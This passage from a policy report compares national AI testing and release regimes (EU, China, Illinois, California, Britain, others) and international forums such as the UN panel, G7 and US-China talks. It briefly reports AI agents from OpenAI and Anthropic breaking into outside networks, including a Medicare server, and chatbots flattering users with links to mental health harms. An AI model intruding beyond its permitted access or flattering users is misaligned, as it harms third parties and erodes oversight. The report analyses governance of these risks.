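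| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last check stops a provider from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything sensitive. It includes harmless questions about subjects such as Chinese history, culture and politics. Assessors draw the samples from larger collections of questions, which the provider has to keep and regularly update.

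The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. The first group includes terrorism and incitement to violence, so the tests may catch some dangerous requests. In its 2024 text, TC260 also told providers to pay attention to malware, biological and chemical weapons, and models that deceive people or copy themselves, but it set no test or pass mark for these dangers.

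The pass marks would be far too low for them anyway. A service can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. Officials may tolerate that rate for rude or politically unwelcome answers, but a single correct set of instructions for spreading a pathogen could be a disaster.

China's rules also leave out models that a company uses only internally, so the agent behind the Medicare breach would not have required a filing. China has the strongest control over release of any country discussed here, but it uses it mainly to regulate content.

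### Illinois requires outside auditors

A government can also require developers to hire independent evaluators, so that it doesn't need its own testing laboratory. Illinois chose this approach in SB 315, which CSIS listed as approved by June 2026. The bill covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, serious crimes that a model commits with little human control, and loss of control. It places duties on the evaluators as well as the developers.

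This approach resembles the auditing of company accounts and could have the same weakness. An evaluator that the developer chooses and pays may lose the client if it finds too many problems. The evaluator also needs to run its own tests, because if it only checks whether the developer followed its safety framework, it could approve tests that were well documented but inadequate.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on disclosure instead and leave outside evaluation optional. In California, large developers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. New York requires them to report within 72 hours. California also protects employees who report dangers, while New York removed a similar clause from its bill.

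California's disclosure law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident mainly if it causes death or injury, so it probably wouldn't have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. The law does require developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries could give officials some warning about unreleased models, though the developers write them.

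Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations by developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. In May 2026, Epoch AI's data showed only three models above that computing threshold and around fifteen more above the EU's lower one, according to CSIS. The real numbers are probably higher, because several leading developers no longer publish enough information for reliable estimates.

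None of these states can simply order a developer to shut down a model because it is too dangerous. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan leave out this requirement. Even the modest laws may not last, since a December 2025 executive order created a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

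| | EU | China | Illinois | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Too little information to judge compliance, or a suspected systemic risk | Launch of a public service that can influence opinion or mobilise people | The developer has a model that the law covers | The developer passes the thresholds for computing power and revenue |
| Tester | The AI Office or its independent experts | The provider or a hired assessor, then cyberspace officials | An independent evaluator | The developer; outside evaluators are optional |
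| What they test | Compliance and systemic risks, such as weapons, cyber offence and loss of control | Training data, answers and refusals | Catastrophic risks, such as weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control | Catastrophic risks, by methods the developer chooses |
| Power to stop release | Yes, case by case, including urgent interim orders | Yes, in practice before every launch | No shutdown power | No shutdown power |

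### Cost, secrecy and skill

Developers object that compulsory tests take money and time. CSIS describes fierce opposition to the outside evaluations in New York's original bill, and industry also fought the version in the EU's code of practice. The evaluator's fee is probably the smaller burden. A $2 million audit would take 0.4% of the annual revenue of the smallest developer that California's main rules cover. Delay can do much more harm, both to the developer and to customers who could have used the new model to find flaws in their own software. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt more than a fine.

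Regulators can limit the expense and delay of testing by examining only the most capable models and accepting good evaluations from other jurisdictions. They can also set themselves deadlines so that slow reviews don't hold up harmless products for months. The EU doesn't evaluate models routinely, which saves most developers the expense, but a dangerous model may go on sale before EU regulators have examined it.

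The objection about secrecy is harder to answer. Every extra copy of a model's weights gives thieves another target, and a developer can't control the safeguards on a stolen model. The EU's implementing regulation requires experts to follow security protocols and protects business secrets in the case file. When an accused company wants to see other firms' confidential documents, normally only named outside lawyers and technical experts can see the full versions, not the company's own staff. Testers can also work on the developer's computers, so the weights don't have to leave them.

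The power to switch off logs still creates a risk, because without them a developer would find it harder to detect an intruder, such as someone who had stolen a tester's password. The Commission may use this power only as far as the evaluation requires. A sensible compromise would be for an independent party to keep the logs where the developer can't read the test questions.

Some critics argue, with some justification, that regulators lack the skill to use their powers. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, a simpler task than testing a frontier model. The Commission was still building its own secure test environments in September, a month after it gained the power to evaluate models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The open letter that Uuk summarises notes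 that the most demanding EU duties rest on companies' own declarations, and calls for staff and tools to check claims about computing power and test results.

The usual reply is that a government can hire experts faster than it can pass a law. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser and can draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts, including Yoshua Bengio. Panel members can conduct evaluations for the Commission, but most presumably have other jobs, so they can't replace a permanent team like UK AISI's.

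Outside specialists could fill some of the gap, but many of the best have worked for the companies they would have to examine. The Commission must consider any contracts an expert has had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months, though it doesn't have to reject the expert because of them. Banning everyone with such contracts would make the evaluations look more independent, but it might leave the Commission with testers who have never worked on a frontier model.

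## Why countries choose differently

The EU and China have given officials legal power over general-purpose models, while Britain and the US federal government still depend on developers' consent. All of them can read the same research on the risks, so the science alone doesn't explain the difference. Five other explanations are plausible, and each leads us to expect a different pattern:

1. Frontier developers. Governments protect companies that bring them jobs, taxes and military advantage. Countries with frontier developers should therefore regulate lightly, and countries without them should be stricter.
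2. Market size. A developer can leave a small market if it dislikes the rules, but it can't easily give up a large one. Large markets should write binding rules, while small ones should host meetings or adopt other people's standards.
3. Technical staff and budget. Governments that can afford good testers should test models, and the rest should rely on companies' paperwork.
4. Legal tradition. Governments should treat AI as they treated earlier technologies, because their officials and courts already know how to apply those laws.
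5. Place between the United States and China. Countries that need American or Chinese models and chips should avoid rules that might annoy their supplier. The two powers themselves should use AI policy to compete for influence.

### Britain puts international agreement before a law

British governments usually regulate how people use a technology, through regulators that already know the industry. Ellie Sweet, a British official, defended this approach in OMFIF's *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus* (2024), where she said she thought it better for expert regulators to apply AI principles in their own fields than to build a new framework. At least 13 British regulators have responsibilities that touch on AI, but none specialises in it, according to Computer Weekly (2026).

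The Labour government promised an exception to this tradition in July 2024, when it said it would seek a law to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models", according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*. The planned bill was narrow and would have required companies to let UK AISI test their models. In June 2025, Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare* reported that ministers had postponed it to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. They promised a broader bill instead, but it never appeared.

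The British government has been cautious about new AI laws, although 88% of Britons in a survey cited by Mediafax wanted it to be able to stop the use of an AI product that poses serious risks. Davé (2026), in *AI Report Card Update!*, suspects a "Washington effect", in which American caution about new laws makes other governments more cautious too.

Ministers' statements have since moved slowly back towards legislation. Hersey (2026) reported that in March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, saw no need to give UK AISI statutory powers because the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong. Glitch's *AI* notes that the King's Speech that year, which sets out the government's planned laws, contained a Regulating for Growth Bill but no AI bill. By August, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their agents' break-ins, Narayan was saying that Britain could legislate if voluntary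 testing no longer protected the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

In October he promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, replied in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the most concrete proposal was to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, partly to improve reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Polo warned that a reporting duty might apply only to the operators of essential services, who are the likely victims. Such a duty would have been little use in the Medicare case, because the victim did not know about the breach until OpenAI emailed.

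In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligent AI. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave Sobel's bill little chance without government support. The government answered the committee on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators. Ten days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He wants the G20, a group of the largest economies, to agree in November 2027 on a "Manchester Compact" covering human control of AI, openness about development and incidents, independent evaluation, and beneficial uses. The government has set no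 timetable for a British AI bill.

There is a good argument for seeking an international agreement before passing a British law. Britain is a medium-sized market, and developers are more likely to accept rules that they also face elsewhere. But the agreement needs American support, and Donald Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (quoted in Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). If the G20 can't agree, Britain will have lost a year without deciding what to do on its own. Burnham has acknowledged that governments may need to act before the summit.

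### The honest broker's dependence on Washington

Burnham presents Britain as an "honest broker" that can bring other countries to an agreement, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) describes this role as a way for Britain to stay relevant while it lags behind the United States and China in building models, and to distinguish itself from the more heavily regulated EU. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) is more critical and portrays a government that can't agree on how far its rules should go or which risks they should address.

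Narayan explained in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that Britain's strategy is to secure enough foreign chips for its immediate needs, find more than one supplier, and build strengths in a few areas so that other countries also depend on Britain. It is not spending large sums of public money on its own frontier language model. UK AISI's testers know things that other governments want to know, and Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, count the institute among these strengths because it was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models.

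This gives Britain influence, but it still depends on American decisions. The Trump administration cut off foreign testers in the autumn without needing British consent. Its earlier decision to restrict Anthropic's Fable model had caused "a major panic" among AI policy thinkers outside the United States, according to Manthorpe in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*. A country in this position has good reasons to avoid a law that American companies and the White House would resent.

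Britain has trouble looking like a neutral broker. Narayan told Reuters that it has access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, which makes it well informed about one side. Matt Clifford, formerly the prime minister's AI adviser, now leads international affairs at Anthropic. Chinese officials may reasonably wonder whose interests Britain would represent.

### The EU regulates what its market can enforce

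The EU fits the market-size explanation best. It has few frontier developers, but American companies want its customers, so it can attach conditions to selling there. Legal tradition explains the form of those conditions. The EU has long required makers of toys, machines and medical devices to show that their products are safe, often by following harmonised standards, and it built the AI Act on the same system.

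Europe also offers some evidence that governments protect their own developers. In late 2023, when France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were trying to catch up with American companies, France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of the models underlying AI products should regulate themselves. They did not get their way, but the countries with the most to lose from binding rules were among the most reluctant to accept them.

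The EU's market power has limits, however. Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2025* notes that Meta and Apple withheld some features or models from Europe because of uncertainty about the rules. A company can put pressure on the EU without leaving it, by launching a product there six months late and letting European businesses complain to their own governments. Demands from industry and some member states to delay the AI Act contributed to the EU's decision to simplify it.

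The EU also passed its AI Act before it had enough staff, which suggests that staff and budgets didn't determine its policy. By the end of 2025, only three member states had named both types of national authority that the Act requires, according to the Takshashila Institution.

### The United States and China both protect and control

The United States is the hardest case for all five explanations, because its policy changed so much while its circumstances stayed largely the same. Under President Biden, developers had to tell the government about very large training runs. Trump revoked the order that required this and gave priority to innovation, but after Mythos Preview he created the NSA's testing process. In September 2026 the administration decided to let companies police themselves on everything else, through the voluntary White House Accord.

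Rivalry with China explains why the administration chose cyber capabilities and a spy agency. But Biden also saw China as a rival and restricted its access to advanced chips, so the rivalry doesn't explain the earlier reversal, and the obvious difference is that a new president had been elected.

The American states provide a better test of whether hosting developers leads to lighter rules, since they share a federal government and the same relationship with China. According to the Takshashila Institution, at least 27 states passed more than 70 AI-related laws in 2025. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, dropped the requirement for outside evaluators, while Illinois, which has no comparable industry, kept it. New York fits this pattern less well, because it also dropped the requirement despite having fewer frontier developers than California. Hosting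 the industry seems to have limited how far California's rules went, but the state was still among the first to regulate frontier models.

China also hosts leading developers, yet it tightly controls the release of public AI services. Its legal tradition explains this better than its industry does. The authorities already supervised websites and apps for unwelcome content, and they applied similar filings and inspections to chatbots. They are less strict where tight rules would slow research. The Takshashila Institution notes that the 2023 measures exempt research and development, internal use, and services meant only for customers abroad.

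China combines this control with diplomacy abroad. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, with 29 founding members that include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia. Caixin Global (2026) describes it as an intergovernmental body outside the UN system and a sign of Beijing's ambition to lead on AI standards and infrastructure. Representatives of more than 100 countries and international organisations attended the conference where it began, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). China offers its partners cooperation on a technology that many of them fear they will otherwise have to buy on American terms, and it doesn't ask them to copy its censorship rules.

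### Six countries with fewer options

Japan and South Korea are useful to compare because both are rich American allies with civil-law systems. South Korea produced more notable models in 2025 than any country except the United States and China. It should therefore regulate more lightly than Japan under the first explanation, but it has a binding law and Japan does not.

South Korea relies mainly on the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, and also has an AI safety institute to study and test advanced models. The Act requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. A large American developer would hardly notice such a fine, unlike one from the EU. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

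Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in early 2024 inside a government technology agency, and several ministries share responsibility for AI. Japan's main instrument for companies is the AI Guidelines for Business, updated in March 2026. Its AI law promotes research and use and contains no penalties for developers. Japan's larger economy would give it more bargaining power than South Korea, so market size doesn't explain the difference between them either.

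Singapore and Switzerland behave much more as their size would suggest. Their markets are too small for a threat of closing them to change a frontier developer's plans, but both countries can invite people who might not otherwise meet. Singapore's digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, opened a sandbox in 2023 where companies can jointly try out ways of testing generative AI. In 2025 Singapore brought together researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere to agree on priorities for safety research. Switzerland's main instrument on frontier AI is the Geneva summit, which its Federal Office of Communications is helping to prepare. The Swiss government decided in 2025 to adapt existing laws sector by sector and join the Council of Europe's AI convention instead of writing a general AI act.

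India has more people than the whole of Europe, but it relies on self-regulation and voluntary disclosure rather than using its market as leverage, as the EU does. Developers may care more about how much customers spend than how many there are. India also wants cheap, useful AI quickly, and strict rules for foreign models could delay that. The Takshashila Institution reported that in 2025 India was still setting up its main bodies, an AI Governance Group and an AI Safety Institute, and was concentrating on multilingual models and public services.

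Canada announced C$50 million for its own AI Safety Institute in 2024, but the country's main instrument for developers is a voluntary code of conduct from 2023. A broad AI bill died when the prime minister suspended parliament in January 2025. This was partly an accident of politics, and with slightly different timing Canada might have had binding rules. In April 2026 Britain named Canada, France and Germany as "middle powers" with which it would work on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Such cooperation could make each of them slightly less dependent on Washington, but France and Germany, unlike Britain and Canada, can already rely on EU law.

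### What 24 countries have put in place

The case studies' findings depend on which countries one picks. The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, published a broader comparison of 24 countries in November 2026. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the assessment. Its writers came from Chinese institutions and the conference's staff, and its contributors included companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent.

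The assessment covers six dimensions, divided into 22 indicators. To rate a country on an indicator, researchers use public sources to answer several yes-or-no questions, 130 in all. They then assign one of five tiers, which from highest to lowest are S, A, B, C and D. Each tier has its own conditions, so researchers don't add up points. On laws and ethics, for example, a country with only a national AI strategy and a set of ethical principles is in tier C. A binding AI rule puts it in tier B. For tier A, a regulator must also have investigated or taken a decision on a specific AI product.

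The assessment covers laws, institutions and standards as they stood on 31 August 2026, and enforcement and other actions that took place between January 2024 and that date. It treats tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". The table shows how often countries reached them.

| Dimension | Ratings in tier S or A | Most common arrangement | Least common arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16 of 24 countries) | Resources for, and checks on, the government's own AI governance (7) |
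| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Identifying and monitoring risks (16) | Registering AI systems and auditing their activity (6) |
| Coordination and capacity building | 41% | Taking part in international bodies (14) | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure and transparency reports (10) | Reporting incidents and near misses (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research and risk modelling (11) | Control over deployment (5) |
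| Accountability | 27% | Rules on agents' permissions and who is responsible for them (about a third) | Governance of data, supply chains and open models (5) |

The 13 high-income countries did best overall, especially on rules, research, evaluation and specialised bodies. The eight upper-middle-income countries and the three poorer ones (Egypt, Ethiopia and India) performed similarly, well below the high-income countries. The upper-middle-income countries were weaker on accountability and international coordination. The three poorer countries were weakest on accountability and on technical safety and evaluation.

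This is some evidence that staff and budgets matter. A country can write a strategy with a few officials, but it needs specialists, tools and steady funding to find a model's weaknesses by attacking it. Money clearly isn't enough, though. Only five countries reached the top two tiers on control over deployment, so at least eight of the 13 rich countries did not.

Oddly, a country can reach tier A on that indicator only if its authorities have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI product since 2024. A government with strong powers but no reason to use them therefore can't score higher than B. A privacy regulator's ban on a chatbot, however, counts in a country's favour even if it has nothing to do with frontier risks.

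The assessment measures arrangements using only public documents, even for questions that require evidence of action. Nobody checked whether an inspection was competent or made people safer. A "no" means only that the researchers found no proof in their sources. This method could not show whether the NSA's classified tests are excellent or useless.

The World Internet Conference says its assessment is not a ranking, and it gives no country an overall score. This is sensible for a sample of 24 countries selected partly for how much information they publish. Another Chinese index, released in Shanghai in July, ranked the United States first and China second, according to China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026). The meaning of such a ranking for frontier safety is unclear, given how differently the two countries use their powers.

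### Which explanations fit the cases

Legal tradition is the best guide to the form a policy takes. The EU adapted its product law, China adapted its internet controls, and Britain turned to its existing regulators. But legal tradition is a poor guide to when governments act or how strict they are. Labour promised a bill in 2024 and postponed it a year later, though Britain's legal tradition had not changed.

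Dependence on the United States fits the British delay much better, and market size helps explain why the EU behaved differently. European hospitals and businesses also rely on American models, yet the Commission is preparing proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. It can do this because neither company would readily give up the European market. The two explanations work better together, since dependence makes a government cautious unless its market is large enough to bargain with. Singapore, Switzerland and Canada fit this pattern reasonably well, but Japan and India don't, because both have more bargaining power than they use.

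The presence of frontier developers only partly explains how strict a government is. Governments that host them often soften their rules, as California did and as France wanted to. But governments without them aren't necessarily strict. Switzerland and Singapore have no such companies, and their laws are not among the toughest in the world. A state can also promote its developers while controlling them, as China does, if it cares enough about what they let the public read.

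Staff and budgets are the weakest explanation for a government's original choice. Britain put £100 million into its taskforce and then recruited the experts, because it had already decided to test models. The United States, though much richer, chose to give its institute far less. Staff and budgets matter more afterwards, when a government has to make its policy work.

None of the five explains the American reversals, or the sudden interest in legislation after the break-ins of summer 2026. Elections and frightening incidents can change a country's policy within months, while its market and legal system hardly change. Another test will come in South Korea, where the promised year without fines ends in January 2027 at the earliest. Officials will then have to decide whether to enforce the AI Basic Act against companies from the United States, which helps defend South Korea.

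## Whether talks should include every state or only a few

Governments regulate AI differently, and they also disagree about which states should take part in international talks. Some prefer a small group of capable states, such as the G7 or just the United States and China. Others want a forum for every member of the United Nations. The summits from Bletchley to Geneva fall between the two, because each host decides whom to invite.

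The case for a small group starts with how concentrated computing power is. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, cite a UN panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. An agreement between these two governments could cover about 90% of that power, far more than an agreement among the other 191 UN members.

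Small groups can also discuss secrets. If a state testing body discovers that a new model can defeat the software that protects most banks, it can tell two or three trusted governments, which then warn their banks. Criminals would probably hear of it too if the body told 193 delegations. But trust matters more than the size of the group. Allied testers already compare methods in the International Network, while two rival governments may tell each other less than either would tell a dozen allies.

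The case for including every state is that countries can bear the risks of AI systems without building them. A hotline between Washington and Beijing would not have warned Australia about the Medicare breach. Connecting every pair of UN members for such warnings would take 18,528 channels (193 × 192 ÷ 2), whereas a central office would need only 193 contacts. Governments also have little reason to enforce a rule they had no say in, and anyone can run an open-weight model in a country that doesn't enforce it.

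But including every state changes the agenda. The organisers of the UN's first meeting on AI governance received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building (help with skills, institutions and infrastructure) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The governments' choice makes sense for a country that can barely power a data centre, but a forum that follows it may spend little time on frontier models.

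### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence, and governments discuss it at the dialogue. The resolution limits both to non-military AI.

The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair it. It reviews existing research and publishes a report every year, with shorter briefs on single subjects in between. It cannot inspect a company or demand a developer's test results, and its reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. The co-chairs defended this last limit in July, telling governments that recommendations would politicise the panel's work.

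In its preliminary report of July 2026, the panel writes that officials need scientific evidence to govern AI but may have to act before the evidence is clear. According to the panel, the length of software tasks that AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind. The panel also documents links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe mental health harms.

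Much of this resembles the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also leads. The panel's main contribution is probably its membership. A government in Africa or Latin America can dismiss a report that Britain commissioned more easily than one from a panel with members from its own region.

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN member states could take part, alongside companies, researchers and civil society, in debates on AI's opportunities, the divide between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights and oversight. The dialogue is for exchanging views and cannot adopt binding rules or order a company to do anything. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030. That target is specific enough to check, but his proposal does not commit any state to it.

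The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who stressed adoption, economic growth and liberty. Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official speaking for the EU, called for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom. Tanner and colleagues also summarise a private discussion among policy specialists later that month. Several participants called the Geneva meeting a partial success, and more than one saw it as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape international AI policy. Others found the debate too abstract.

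The panel has a three-year mandate, but the dialogue it was created to inform is due to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. Unless the General Assembly extends the dialogue, it will end before the panel's mandate does.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

In its official statements, China supports the UN route. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the UN should be the "main channel" for governing AI. But China has also founded its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, President Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's Asia-Pacific summit, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026.

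Those 29 countries make up 15% of the UN's membership. The organisation has a provisional headquarters in Shanghai, and Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. They offer to help members build their own AI and close what they call the "intelligence gap". At the same conference, China's planning agency published an action plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, which include computing power and open ecosystems as well as security governance.

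The specialists at the July discussion noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and some thought the launch was mostly for show. They said China had so far helped other countries more by releasing free models than by making diplomatic promises. Their criticism may be too harsh, since the organisation was less than a week old and founding agreements usually set up institutions before those institutions write any rules. Still, the published aims include no guidance for developers on what to do about a dangerous model.

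The United States and the EU both stayed out of the Shanghai organisation. The Trump administration opposes "any form of globalist regulation", in the president's words, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In December 2025 the State Department launched its own group, Pax Silica, to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. The EU joined Pax Silica in June 2026, three weeks before the signing in Shanghai. Its decision can't have been a reply to the Shanghai agreement, but it shows that the EU found Pax Silica more useful. Many of Pax Silica's members hope for reassurance that they will keep their access to American frontier models, and the Shanghai organisation cannot give them that reassurance.

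In November the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI. Jiemian reported that when asked about it, the Chinese spokesperson Mao Ning said countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive groups. Some of the specialists feared that Pax Silica and the Shanghai organisation would divide the debate into two camps. A country that needs American models and Chinese investment would then have to choose, even though neither group has yet agreed on any rule for frontier safety.

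### The G7 at Évian

The G7 consists of seven rich democracies: the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada. It met at Évian in France from 15 to 17 June 2026. France invited executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral AI to a working lunch with the leaders. A UN meeting could not easily put so many frontier developers and heads of government around one table.

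On AI, the leaders agreed most firmly about children. They called for systems that suit a child's age, for example in how a chatbot talks, and for joint action against AI-generated sexual abuse material. They also discussed supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents, but Tanner and colleagues report no agreement on incidents.

The G7's most useful instrument for frontier AI is the older Hiroshima AI Process, which began during Japan's presidency in 2023. Companies voluntarily answer a common set of questions about how they manage risks, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers. Anyone can check whether a developer has answered and compare its answers with a competitor's. Ministers updated the questions in May 2026, but the leaders did not mention the process in their texts from Évian. Without the leaders' support, companies may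 feel little pressure to answer well.

France also invited India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partners, but not China. The G7 can therefore coordinate the democracies that host frontier developers, but it cannot reach agreements with China, the only rival whose models come close to theirs.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

President Trump and President Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round of a new dialogue on AI. Officials had met for an AI dialogue under President Biden more than two years earlier. At the time of the new dialogue, Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

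The two leaders then met in Washington, and each government published an account of their agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts, which are almost identical. The countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a "communication channel" for incidents. The American account uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses AI, and it sets the next exchange for "by November" rather than "in November".

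A channel of this kind could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company's network during a test. Chinese officials might take the intrusion for an attack, and a prompt explanation could stop them from retaliating. But neither text specifies what counts as an incident or who would answer the call. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

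Officials also can't report an incident they don't know about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably hire technical staff to run the channel. OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach about four weeks before telling Australia. If the server had been Chinese, a hotline would have been useless during those weeks unless the company had told American officials. Fewer than 30% of the countries in the World Internet Conference's sample have stable arrangements for reporting incidents.

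Some Chinese commentators want similar details. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that the November round define "major risk" and settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if a government fails to report one. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion piece for the Chinese magazine Caixin, Abiri (2026) argued that the talks should next cover what developers must do before releasing a system.

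The American side had also raised that subject. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be unusual because the American tests are classified and China's published pass marks mainly concern content. Each side might also worry that sharing a good test would help the other build a more capable model.

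Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The table shows what has come out of the talks so far.

| Occasion in 2026 | What the leaders agreed | In writing? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | To keep talking, at most | No | Any commitment |
| September, Washington | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | Yes, in separate statements | A definition of an incident, a reporting deadline and contact points |
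| November, Shenzhen | According to Bessent, that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI | No | Which decisions, how much human involvement, and any way to monitor it |
| November, after Trump's return | According to Trump, that the two countries would have "joint guardrails" on AI | No | Content, date and method |

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent described the military understanding on television the day after the meeting. The Chinese version was vaguer. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems, and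 that it is unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation.

Xi and President Biden had agreed in November 2024 that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That promise covered far less than the one Bessent described, but both governments included it in their written accounts. Trump's guardrails are even vaguer. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that nobody had explained what they would contain or how the two countries would apply them.

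United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had set the exchange for 27 November, but whether it took place remains unconfirmed.

Trade disputes make progress harder. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a panel discussion that September's modest results might already be close to the most the two countries can manage. He still thought talks could help each side understand the risks and build some confidence.

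Australia hasn't waited for the two powers. Its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, travelled to Beijing and agreed with Li Qiang to set up a Chinese–Australian dialogue on AI safety, governance and uses, according to United Daily News' *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制*. A medium-sized country can get its own channel, though Australia's is with China, not with the country whose company broke into an Australian server.

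### Which forum has produced something to check

An agreement is specific enough to check when an outsider can tell who must do what, by what date, and where to find the evidence. None of these forums has produced an agreement on frontier AI that fully meets this standard.

The UN has made the most procedural progress. Its panel must report to governments every year and has delivered its first report, and the place and date of the second dialogue are set, but none of this requires developers to do anything. The Hiroshima process shows what individual companies say they do, though they can decline to answer. The United States and China have promised something more practical than either, but so far they have published only their intention to do it. The Seoul commitments remain more detailed than anything from these forums, which supports the case for small groups, although companies made those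 commitments, not governments.

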